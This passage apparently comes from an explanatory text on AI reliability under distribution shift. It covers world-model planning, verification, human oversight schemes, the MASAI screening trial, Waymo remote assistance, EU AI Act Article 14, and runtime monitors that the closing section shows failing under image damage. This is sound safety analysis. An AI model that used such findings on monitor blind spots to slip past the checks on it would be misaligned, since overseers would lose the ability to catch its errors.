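The hat marks a prediction. Feeding the predicted state back into P gives the state after two actions, then three, and so on. The system does this for many sequences of H actions, uses a cost function C to score the state in which each sequence ends, and picks the cheapest:

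$$(a_t^*, \dots, a_{t+H-1}^*) = \arg\min_{a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}} C(\hat{s}_{t+H})$$

It takes only the first action of the winning sequence, observes what happened and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control.

Suppose the car from the opening example is 12 metres from the line, moving at 8 m/s, and plans two seconds ahead. In each second it can coast, brake gently (losing 4 m/s) or brake hard (losing 8 m/s). Its state is its distance d from the line and its speed v. If braking takes b off the speed in one second, the model predicts

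$$v' = v - b, \qquad d' = d - \frac{v + v'}{2}$$

until the car stops. The cost is the final distance from the line in metres plus the final speed in m/s. On the slippery road the tyres can take off at most 4 m/s each second, so braking hard achieves no more than braking gently. The table shows four of the nine possible plans.

| First second, then next second | Result on a dry road | Cost | Result on a slippery road | Cost |
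|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast, coast | 4 m past the line at 8 m/s | 12 | 4 m past the line at 8 m/s | 12 |
| Coast, brake hard | Stopped at the line | 0 | 2 m past the line at 4 m/s | 6 |
| Brake gently, brake gently | Stopped 4 m short | 4 | Stopped 4 m short | 4 |
| Brake hard, brake hard | Stopped 8 m short | 8 | Stopped 4 m short | 4 |

On a dry road, the best-scoring plan is to coast and then brake hard. When the grip figure changes, the best-scoring plans brake in both seconds, so the car starts braking at once. The same model and search have produced different behaviour in a condition for which the car has no recordings.

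Suppose, in the same example, that the road is slippery but the model still uses the dry-road figure. The car coasts for the first second. Its sensors then correctly show that it is 4 metres from the line at 8 m/s, but it now needs 8 metres to stop. Observing and replanning can correct an error only while there is still time to act. Optimising the plan can also make such errors more dangerous, because the search may favour a plan that leaves no margin.

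### Robot arms and Minecraft

V-JEPA 2 uses this procedure to control real robot arms. Assran and colleagues first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict the representations of the hidden parts. Ordinary video doesn't show what a robot's commands do, so they then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm, including failed attempts. The predictor takes the image, the arm's position and a command, and predicts the representation of the next frame.

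A person sets the task by supplying a photograph of the desired result. The cost of a sequence of actions is the distance between the predicted representation and that of the photograph:

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat{a}_{1:T}) = \lVert P(\hat{a}_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1$$

Here z_k represents the current image, z_g the goal image and s_k the arm's position, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. The arm can move in too many ways for the system to try them all, so the system samples 800 movements, keeps the best and samples again around those, for ten rounds.

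Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that were not in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded actions. Octo had learned from over a million recorded robot movements, and the team trained it further on the dataset that V-JEPA 2's robot recordings came from. The figures are averages over the two laboratories, with ten trials in each.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
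|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

This result is encouraging for world models because the system that predicts did much better than the one that imitates in places new to both. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning, because V-JEPA 2 had also learned from a vast amount of video. Having a world model is also not enough by itself. The team adapted Cosmos, NVIDIA's video-generating model, to the same robot. In the one laboratory where they compared the two, Cosmos never completed a pick-and-place task and took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2.

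People also did part of the planning. For each pick-and-place task they supplied two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The model has to infer the direction of the arm's movements from the picture, so they also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

Searching for each action is slow. The Dreamer systems avoid it by using a world model to train a policy in advance, which then goes straight from state to action. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human recordings or a designed series of lessons. Every Dreamer agent trained on Minecraft for the paper found diamonds within 100 million steps, but each had to play the real game to learn.

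*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) removed that requirement. Its agent, Dreamer 4, first learned to predict video of the game from recordings of people playing, which included their mouse and keyboard actions. It then learned to predict the players' actions and rewards, and finally improved its policy by practising inside the model's predictions. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds without practising in the real game, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It used a hundredth of the data that OpenAI's earlier offline agent needed. This result shows that an agent can learn the task this way, but not that it can complete the task reliably.

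Hafner and colleagues also kept the agent's task from directly influencing the model's predictions. In the recordings, players who are looking for diamonds presumably find them more often than players who aren't. A model that received the task could therefore learn to predict diamonds whatever the agent did, which would make it useless for choosing actions.

Practising in a world model matters most where real mistakes are harmful. Kazantzidis and colleagues point out that a car learning by trial and error would have to hit a post to learn not to hit posts. They trained a world model on recordings of a car-racing game and had people drive inside it, where leaving the road did no damage. The people then compared pairs of clips and gave reasons for their preferences, for example that one car had driven onto the grass. The system used these judgements to score its plans, because a world model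 predicts what an action will lead to but not whether anyone wants that result.

### Simulating rare events

Developers can also use a world model to train and test another system. In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates simulated drives for its cars. Waymo built the model by further training Genie 3, a general simulator from Google DeepMind, to produce laser distance measurements as well as camera images.

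Most driving simulators learn only from a company's own journeys, so they have little information about events its cars have never encountered. Waymo's simulator is built on Genie 3, which had already learned from a huge and varied collection of videos, so it can simulate a tornado, an elephant in the road or a flooded suburban street. Engineers can describe the weather in words, rearrange the road and other traffic, or change what the car does. For example, they can replay a real drive in which the car gave way and see whether it could safely have gone ahead. They can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded in the same place.

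Simulation could provide evidence about driving on winter roads sooner. Waymo's examples include light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. But the announcement gives no figures for how closely the simulations match real drives, so we can't tell from it how reliably a good result in simulated snow predicts performance in real snow. Simulated snow that looks right on camera could still have the wrong effect on tyres or laser readings.

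### Checking actions before a system takes them

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a more ambitious use of world models. Developers would write a safety specification that states mathematically which outcomes are acceptable, and a world model would describe how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier would then have to prove that, according to the model, the system meets the specification or the chance of a violation is below some limit.

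Suppose the specification for the car is that it must never cross the line, and the world model allows for any grip from slippery to dry. The verifier rejects the plan to coast and then brake hard, because on a slippery road the car would stop 4 metres past the line. It accepts the plan to brake gently throughout, which stops the car in time at any grip in that range. The check doesn't depend on how the system came up with the plan, so it could work even for a system whose reasoning nobody understands.

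The proof is reliable only to the extent that the world model is accurate. On ice, where the car might lose 2 m/s each second, it would need 16 metres to stop and the approved plan would fail, even though the proof contained no mistake. A car's brakes are also much easier to model than the effects of a chatbot's medical advice. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop tools for this approach.

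Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) warn in *General agents contain world models* that AI systems may become capable faster than people can build accurate models of the environments those systems act in. They suggest extracting a model from the capable system itself. This proposal depends on whether such a system must contain a model.

### Whether capable agents need a world model

Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind show that an agent that performs well enough across a wide enough range of situations must have learned a world model, whatever its design. They count against Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that a system can behave intelligently by reacting to it without an internal copy.

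*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent whose payoff depends on its decision and its environment. A causal model of the environment shows which variables directly affect which others, and with what probabilities. A shift is an outside change to some of the variables, such as fixing one at a certain value, or a random mixture of such changes. The agent knows which shift has occurred but can't retrain. Its regret is the best achievable average payoff minus its own average payoff.

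If the agent's regret is at most δ under every such shift, its decisions are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the payoff. The model's error is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The theorem assumes that the environment can affect which decision is best and that the decision doesn't change the environment. It holds for almost all environments. The only exceptions are those where the probabilities balance exactly.

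The proof uses the agent's decisions to measure probabilities. Suppose an agent gains 1 point for carrying an umbrella in the rain, loses 1 for carrying it in dry weather and gets nothing for leaving it at home. It should carry the umbrella when rain is more likely than not. Let r be the unknown chance of rain when air pressure is low. A researcher tells the agent that someone will force the pressure low with probability p and otherwise prevent rain, so the chance of rain is p × r. If the agent starts carrying the umbrella when p passes 0.625, then 0.625 × r = 0.5, so r is 0.8.

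Forcing down the needle of a barometer would not affect the rain, so a low-regret agent would ignore the needle when deciding whether to take an umbrella. An agent that had only learned that a low needle goes with rain would take one unnecessarily. The researcher can tell causes from correlations and reconstruct the whole model by asking what the agent would do under enough different shifts.

This result applies to distribution shift. With enough winter data, the flu program can learn p(x, y) perfectly. To adapt to summer, though, it has to rely on p(x|y) staying the same, which is reasonable because flu causes fever and not the reverse. Richens and Everitt note that data from one setting generally isn't enough to determine the direction of causation. That information has to come from another source, such as an experiment, data from other settings or human knowledge.

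They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under such shifts. Robustness to every shift is a very strong requirement, however, and they expect an agent that copes with fewer shifts to reveal only part of the causal model. The restriction to decisions that don't affect the environment also excludes most robots. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up whose title claims the result "even under mediation", meaning for decisions that do affect the environment.

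Richens and colleagues (2025) study agents that act repeatedly to reach goals. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe the state fully and get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent must handle goals with up to n steps, and its chance of reaching each one must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Its behaviour then determines the probability P of each transition with an error of at most

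$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a robot opens a stiff door with unknown probability P on each attempt. A researcher tells it to make 100 attempts and either succeed at most r times or succeed more than r times. A good agent pursues whichever goal it is more likely to achieve, and its actions show which one it has chosen. As r increases, the agent switches from the second goal to the first near the median number of successes. If it switches at around 30, P is about 0.3.

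Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents broke the theorem's assumptions by failing some goals completely, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. This error fell as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

The bound is much less useful for rare events. For goals of up to 101 steps and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 8 percentage points for a transition with a probability of 50%. For one with a probability of 1%, the error can be up to 1.6 points, which is larger than the probability itself. A very capable agent could therefore have learned nothing about an event that happens one time in a hundred. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents that pursue only immediate results need not have learned any of these probabilities.

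The 2025 theorem covers new goals in an unchanged environment, so it does not apply to distribution shift. The 2025 paper also shows that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. The 2024 theorem is the relevant one for pattern failures.

Both theorems assume an agent that already performs well and establish what it must have learned. They don't show that training will produce a world model, that a model someone has built is accurate, or that an agent containing a model uses it to plan. Richens and Everitt state that if the training data don't determine the causal model, the agent can't learn it. Even if all robust agents have world models, a robot with a world model may not be robust, so a company would still have to demonstrate its robot's robustness directly.

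### What a world model costs

Training a general model of the physical world takes a lot of data and computing. Assran and colleagues estimate that training their largest encoder entirely on long, high-resolution clips would have taken one graphics processor about 60 years. They cut this by a factor of 8.4, to about seven years, by using short, low-resolution clips for most of the training. Further uses of the same encoder can require far fewer resources. The robot arm, for example, needed less than 62 hours of additional recordings.

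Planning further ahead is also harder. The car with three choices each second had nine plans to compare over two seconds, but would have 59,049 over ten. Prediction errors also accumulate. If each step has an independent 99% chance of being right, a 100-step sequence has only a 37% chance of being entirely right. Assran and colleagues list both problems as limits on their system. Even when people supplied intermediate goals, a pick-and-place task took up to 18 actions, which required nearly five minutes of computation.

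Validating the model may be the hardest part. Suppose a developer simulates 30,000 trips in snow without a failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate in simulated snow is below one in 10,000. But if the simulator misrepresents 1% of real snowy trips, and the car would fail on all of those, the real failure rate is at least 1%, and more simulated trips would not reveal it. The developer has to compare the simulator with real drives in snow, and would need about 300 drives without a serious mismatch just to show that such mismatches affect fewer than 1% of trips.

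This work can be worthwhile because a good model can reduce the number of conditions that need separate tests. The road described by five features, each divided into four bands, had 1,024 combinations of conditions to test. If engineers can show that each feature acts through its own mechanism, they could test each feature's bands separately, or 20 conditions in all. But they would then miss any effect that appears only when features combine, such as glare on a wet road, unless the model already included it.

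## The case for human oversight

Engineers have to decide in advance where a restricted system may operate, or which causes a world model should include, and either approach can fail in a case that nobody thought of. A person can deal with such a case after it arises, which is the main argument for human oversight. Oversight raises c, the share of failures caught in time, in the formula for expected harm.

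Testing before release covers only a limited sample of the conditions a system may meet later, as Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) point out in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*. More tests cover more conditions, but the world keeps changing after testing ends. The Berkeley computer scientist Benjamin Plaut adds in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that training data sometimes contain no answer at all. His example is a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop. If a vase now stands in the way, the robot's training is equally consistent with breaking, protecting or ignoring it. Marcus's network had the same problem with the last digit. A better learning algorithm couldn't work out from the robot's data what to do about the vase, but almost any person could, because people know about vases from the rest of their lives.

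Human oversight also gives people someone to hold responsible. A patient can ask a doctor to explain a diagnosis, and a court can hold the doctor or the hospital liable, but no one can hold a program to account in this way. Naming a responsible person doesn't by itself prevent errors, though. Someone with ten seconds per case and no authority to overrule the program can be blamed for its failures but can't stop them.

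A human reviewer helps more when their errors differ from the program's. If the program gets 5% of cases wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of those errors, 1% of all cases are still wrong. If the reviewer catches only 40%, perhaps because both make the same mistake on a poor photograph, 3% are still wrong.

### When the person acts and what they see

A person who approves each decision before it takes effect can catch errors that are visible in the proposal, such as a $5,000 refund on a $50 order, even if the system gave no sign of a problem, but not errors that depend on information missing from the screen. The system has to wait for approval, and the person needs enough time to form their own view, which can take nearly as long as doing the job without the system. With less time, they can check only that the answer looks plausible.

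In one form of oversight, a person watches the system as it works and stops it if necessary. This works for failures that develop slowly and visibly, such as a warehouse robot drifting towards a shelf. It is of little use when a single action does the damage, such as deleting a file, or when events move too fast. A car travelling at 8 metres per second covers 24 metres if its supervisor takes three seconds to notice a problem and react. The supervisor also has to pay attention the whole time, although usually nothing goes wrong.

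Flehmig and colleagues propose helping this supervisor with alerts about unfamiliar inputs and a display of the system's internal workings. They want both because an alert shows only that an input is new, and the system may still handle it correctly. Their framework is a conceptual proposal, not a tested product.

A person who answers when asked sees only the cases the system refers to them. They may spend several minutes on each if the system can wait safely. They can prevent errors in cases the system flags as uncertain, but they never see the ones it gets wrong with high confidence.

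People who review a program's decisions afterwards can take as long as they like, and they may know how each case turned out. They can also look at many cases together and find errors that no single decision would reveal, such as a refund program turning down most customers from one region. But they are too late to prevent the first harm. If a program repeats an error 50 times a day and reviewers find it after a week, it has already harmed 350 customers. That delay is acceptable for a refund, which the company can still pay, but not for an operation on the wrong knee.

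### Learning to defer

A system that asks for help needs a rule for choosing which cases to send. It could send whatever it finds difficult, but a case that is difficult for the machine may be just as difficult for the person. Learning to defer, a method that Madras, Pitassi and Zemel named in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), takes both into account. Let e_M(x) be the machine's expected error on case x, e_P(x) the person's expected error, and k the cost of asking, measured in the same units. The machine sends the case to the person if

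$$e_P(x) + k < e_M(x)$$

In an invented example, a program reads chest X-rays and k is 2%, meaning that taking up a radiologist's time is as bad as a 2% chance of an error.

| X-ray | Machine's expected error | Person's expected error | Person's error plus cost of asking | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 1% | 4% | 6% | Machine |
| Unusual implant | 30% | 5% | 7% | Person |
| Badly blurred | 40% | 39% | 41% | Machine |

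A program that considered only its own chance of error would also have sent the radiologist the blurred image, taking up time for almost no benefit. A sensible clinic would take another X-ray, which the rule can include as another option with its own chance of error and penalty. Averaged over the three images and including the penalty for asking the radiologist, the rule does as much harm as an error rate of 16%. The figure is 18% if the radiologist decides every case and about 24% if the machine does.

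Developers can train the machine and the rule together. Training can then concentrate on the images that won't go to a radiologist. This requires records of people's decisions on the same cases, along with the right answers. Those records come from the old conditions, so a shift can make both error estimates wrong. If the machine's error on an unfamiliar case is wrongly estimated at 1%, the machine will keep that case. The penalty k for asking a person isn't fixed either, because people take longer to answer each question when they are busy.

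### Asking before an irreversible mistake

Learning to defer averages errors over many cases, but some errors rule out any later recovery. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees essentially try every action to see what works. Suppose an agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to none. The agent can't find out which is which without trying one, so it needs outside information. The paper's solution is a mentor, a person who, whenever the agent asks, shows it what they would do.

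Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent that faces T situations in a row. In each one it sees an input xₜ and either acts or asks. Let μₜ be the chance that an action avoids catastrophe at step t, so that the chance of avoiding it throughout is the product of these values. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own:

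$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \text{mentor's action}) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \text{agent's action})$$

The standard goal in this field is for the average loss per step to approach zero, which would allow a thousand crashes in a million trips. Plaut and colleagues instead require the total regret to approach zero.

Having a mentor isn't enough to prevent catastrophe. If the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls to zero, its regret can approach 1 in the worst case, meaning the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the inputs into so many regions, each with its own right answer, that the agent never gets advice about most of them.

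The positive result therefore needs further assumptions. One is local generalisation, which means that advice for one input remains nearly as good for a similar input. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x and K is a constant, then

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi(x'))| \le K \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The mentor's way of deciding must also belong to a known family of rules that an algorithm could learn if errors were harmless.

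The agent gives each candidate rule a weight and uses the weights to choose a rule. At random steps, it asks the mentor what to do and uses the answer to update the weights. It also asks for help when the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. The random questions keep wrong actions rare, and the distance check limits how dangerous they can be, because the agent acts alone only when the mentor did the same thing in a similar situation.

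Under these assumptions, the agent's regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero as T grows. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended this result to agents whose actions change their later situations and that must earn rewards as well as avoid disaster. The agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor and its rate of asking both go to zero, even though nobody resets it after a mistake.

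However, the rate of questions can fall very slowly. In the 2024 result, if n numbers describe each input, the bound on the share of steps with a question shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, that factor after a million steps is 0.10 when n is 1 but 0.72 when n is 10. An image contains far more than ten numbers, though a good summary of it might not. Plaut doesn't intend the algorithm for practical use and offers the theorem as support for the general approach.

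The guarantee also depends on the mentor, since an agent that matches a careless mentor will be careless too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid a high-stakes application if no almost-always-safe mentor exists for it. One version of their theorem allows the inputs to change in any way, so it covers covariate shift, but the mentor's policy has to stay the same, which excludes most concept shift. The agent must also be able to measure exactly how similar two situations are, which Plaut calls unrealistic. In the model, the mentor answers immediately. For real systems, he suggests that the agent do nothing or follow a safe fallback until help arrives, which is easier for a coffee robot than for a car on a motorway.

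### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that people and AI can share work safely comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial of breast screening. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to AI-supported reading.

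In the AI-supported group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For scores of 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were told to read the image before switching the marks on. Mammograms that the software failed to analyse went through the standard process.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found and the workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Interval cancers are those that screening doesn't detect and doctors diagnose before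 the next screening or within two years.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

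AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers per woman screened with 44% fewer readings. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its goal of ruling out a 20% increase, but it didn't show a reduction.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, but based on the published rates, that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of that gap may be chance. The rest of the gap would mean that many of the extra cancers would otherwise have been found later or perhaps never, and treating a cancer that would never have caused problems is a harm. However, Hernström and colleagues found that 53 of the 76 were invasive and that the lowest-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts did not increase.

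The division of labour probably worked because the program determined how much attention each mammogram received, while radiologists decided what it showed. The program gave 7.2% of mammograms the top score, but radiologists recalled only 2.1% of the women. Their instructions were to recall women in the riskiest 1% or so unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 38.9% of that group. Recalling so few women kept the number of false alarms almost unchanged. Every mammogram was also read by at least one radiologist, so a low score alone could not clear a woman.

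Radiologists saw the AI's risk scores as they read the scans. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to make them more alert to cancer when the risk was high and less likely to raise a false alarm when it was low. But a wrongly low score could both remove the second reader and make the first less suspicious. Screening with AI found invasive lobular cancer, a common type, less often (31 cases compared with 40), though the difference could easily be due to chance.

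The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the scores, the marks or the second readings, because they were introduced together. Two earlier studies that used AI differently found only 4–5% more cancers, but their software also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison whether MASAI's way of working was better. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may also have become better at using the program with practice. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the interim analysis of 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

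MASAI did not test distribution shift. All the women came from one Swedish region, and the trial used one manufacturer's mammography machines and one version of the program. One small sign of a mismatch was that Transpara gave 7.2% of mammograms the top score, when its calibration should have produced about 10%. Radiologists coped with that, but a new type of scanner would be a far bigger change. If a new scanner caused misleadingly low scores, the system would remove the second reader from mammograms that needed one.

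A software update can also change the division of labour. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara, a mammography program. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. MASAI used version 1.7, so a clinic with another version can't assume that it will get the same results, even if the newer version seems better.

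### Waymo's remote assistance

Waymo's driverless taxis ask people for help in ambiguous situations, such as when traffic cones may or may not close a lane. A remote assistant sees the car's camera images and a three-dimensional picture of what its sensors have detected. The assistant can answer the car's question, mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path.

The assistants don't steer, brake or accelerate. Waymo says the car can reject their advice, and keeps checking for pedestrians and other traffic while following it. If a car can't continue even with advice, Waymo can send someone to it.

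A remote assistant who needs five seconds to look and reply is too slow to prevent a collision, so the car has to handle emergencies by itself and be able to wait safely for an answer. Remote assistance can help with a confusing set of cones, but not with a flooded road that the car misidentifies as an ordinary wet one, because the car will not request help.

Since most driving requires no human help, a few people can support a large fleet. In February 2026, Waymo told US Senator Ed Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for around 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

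### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will make human oversight compulsory for many systems. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special rules for high-risk AI, which includes systems that help to select job applicants or decide who gets credit. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people in charge must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

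- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. This is unusual in a law about machines because it accounts for failures by the overseer. But awareness helps little if people miss errors even when they know about the bias, and the article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

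Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border work. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Driverless cars mostly fall outside these rules, because the EU regulates vehicles separately.

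These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts.

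### Wages, delay and volume

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 refund requests a day and the people who oversee it cost $30 an hour. The table gives a rough cost for each arrangement, based on invented but plausible times.

| Arrangement | Work involved | Hours a day | Cost a day | Who waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each decision | 1 minute per request | 167 | $5,000 | Every customer |
| Watch and interrupt | 6 minutes per request, 10 watched at once | 100 | $3,000 | Only customers whose requests someone stops |
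| Answer when asked | 5 minutes on 2% of requests | 17 | $500 | The 2% |
| Review afterwards | 5 minutes on 1% of requests | 8 | $250 | Nobody |

Having staff answer only the agent's questions costs a tenth as much as having them approve every action, but only while unusual requests stay rare. If a fault in the payment system raises their share from 2% to 20%, the questions will take 167 hours to answer, and the company has staff for only 17. Most customers then wait for days, or the agent has to decide without help. Distribution shift can easily cause such a surge because it affects many cases at once, as Waymo found during a blackout in San Francisco. A company can pay for spare staff, but they will have little to do on ordinary days.

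Oversight also costs more per error as systems improve. If the refund agent makes one error in 1,000 requests, people who approve every request spend about 17 hours, or $500, for each error they could catch, and more if they miss some. At one error in 100,000, the cost rises to $50,000. That is more than a shop would pay to prevent a mistaken refund, but it could be worth paying to prevent an aircraft crash.

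## Can a system tell that it has left its operating domain?

Human oversight takes little time if people handle only the cases a system refers to them, but this works only if the system detects unusual cases. Restricting where a system operates depends on the same ability. A company can forbid its taxis to enter flooded roads, but the rule has no effect unless the car, or someone watching the weather, can tell that a road is flooded. Planning with a world model also depends on it, because a car that doesn't detect that the road is wet will keep choosing plans that suit a dry one.

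Some limits are easy to check, because a self-driving taxi can measure its position and an aircraft can measure its altitude. Limits are harder to check when they concern what a camera image shows, or whether the image resembles the ones the model learned from. The monitor then usually has to learn from data as well, so it can fail for the same reasons as the system it checks.

### Three kinds of monitor

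*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors into three kinds by what they check for.

An operating-domain monitor compares measured conditions, such as an aircraft's distance from the runway and how steeply it is banking, with written limits. It can reject an input before the model processes it. Because its rules are explicit, engineers can verify them and regulators can certify them. But it can't respond to a condition if nobody wrote a limit for it or fitted a sensor to measure it.

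An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor compares the input itself with the training data. An aircraft may be in the right place in clear daylight while its camera produces an image brighter than any in that data. Dario and colleagues reserve the term OOD for unfamiliar inputs like this one that occur inside the operating domain, although most researchers use it more broadly. Checking brightness is fairly simple, but detecting an unfamiliar object is much harder because the monitor has to interpret the image.

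An out-of-model-scope monitor checks for signs that the model is getting a given input wrong. It looks for these signs in the model's internal numbers or in its output, such as a runway that appears in one video frame and vanishes in the next. It can catch errors even on inputs that look familiar. Hodge and colleagues attribute some of these errors to the training process, which can leave a gap in what the model learned even where the data were adequate.

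A model may be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would reject some right answers and let some wrong ones through.

### Finding a runway

Dario and colleagues tried all three kinds on a small vision model that locates the runway in images taken during landing. They trained the model on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They used a strict standard, counting an answer as correct only if the overlap between the model's box and the correct box was at least 70% of the total area the two boxes covered. The model was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

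The operating-domain monitor checked that the aircraft's position and angles were within the normal range for a landing. It couldn't check the weather because the images' records didn't include it. The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, number of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are). It rejected the image if any of these was more extreme than in nearly all the training images. For the model-scope monitor, the team recorded the values in a late layer of the model each time the model correctly found a runway in training, then drew boundaries around groups of similar values. The monitor rejected detections whose values fell outside every boundary.

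The first three columns of figures are percentages of all test images. The last is calculated from them.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Right answers rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

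The three monitors together caught 48% of the errors, more than any one or two of them did, so they complement one another. But they also rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The model-scope monitor was the best at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the other two were only slightly better than chance.

This is a little unfair to the operating-domain monitor, which is meant to keep the system within the conditions where someone has validated it, even if the model would also have worked elsewhere. Dario and colleagues also chose simple detectors to illustrate the three categories, but still conclude that their monitors reject too much for use in safety-critical systems.

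They then damaged the test images in five ways, each at three strengths. They left the aircraft's recorded position unchanged, so the operating-domain monitor could not detect the damage. These are some of the results, again as percentages of all images.

| Damage | Model's errors | Errors caught by OOD monitor | Right answers rejected by OOD monitor | Errors caught by model-scope monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
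| Light noise | 31.9 | 31.9 | 67.9 | 3.9 |
| Heavy noise | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 |
| Heavy fog | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 |

The OOD monitor rejected practically every noisy image. That is the right response to a broken camera, but under light noise the model still got two thirds of the images right, so the monitor discarded many correct answers. With medium frosted blur, the same monitor caught fewer than one error in six. The model-scope monitor, which had done best on undamaged images, caught about one error in 17 under heavy noise. Dario and colleagues explain that it relies on the internal workings of the model, which the noise also disrupts. A monitor that works well against one kind of shift can therefore be nearly useless against another, and developers can test it only against the kinds they think of.

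### How a detector computes a score

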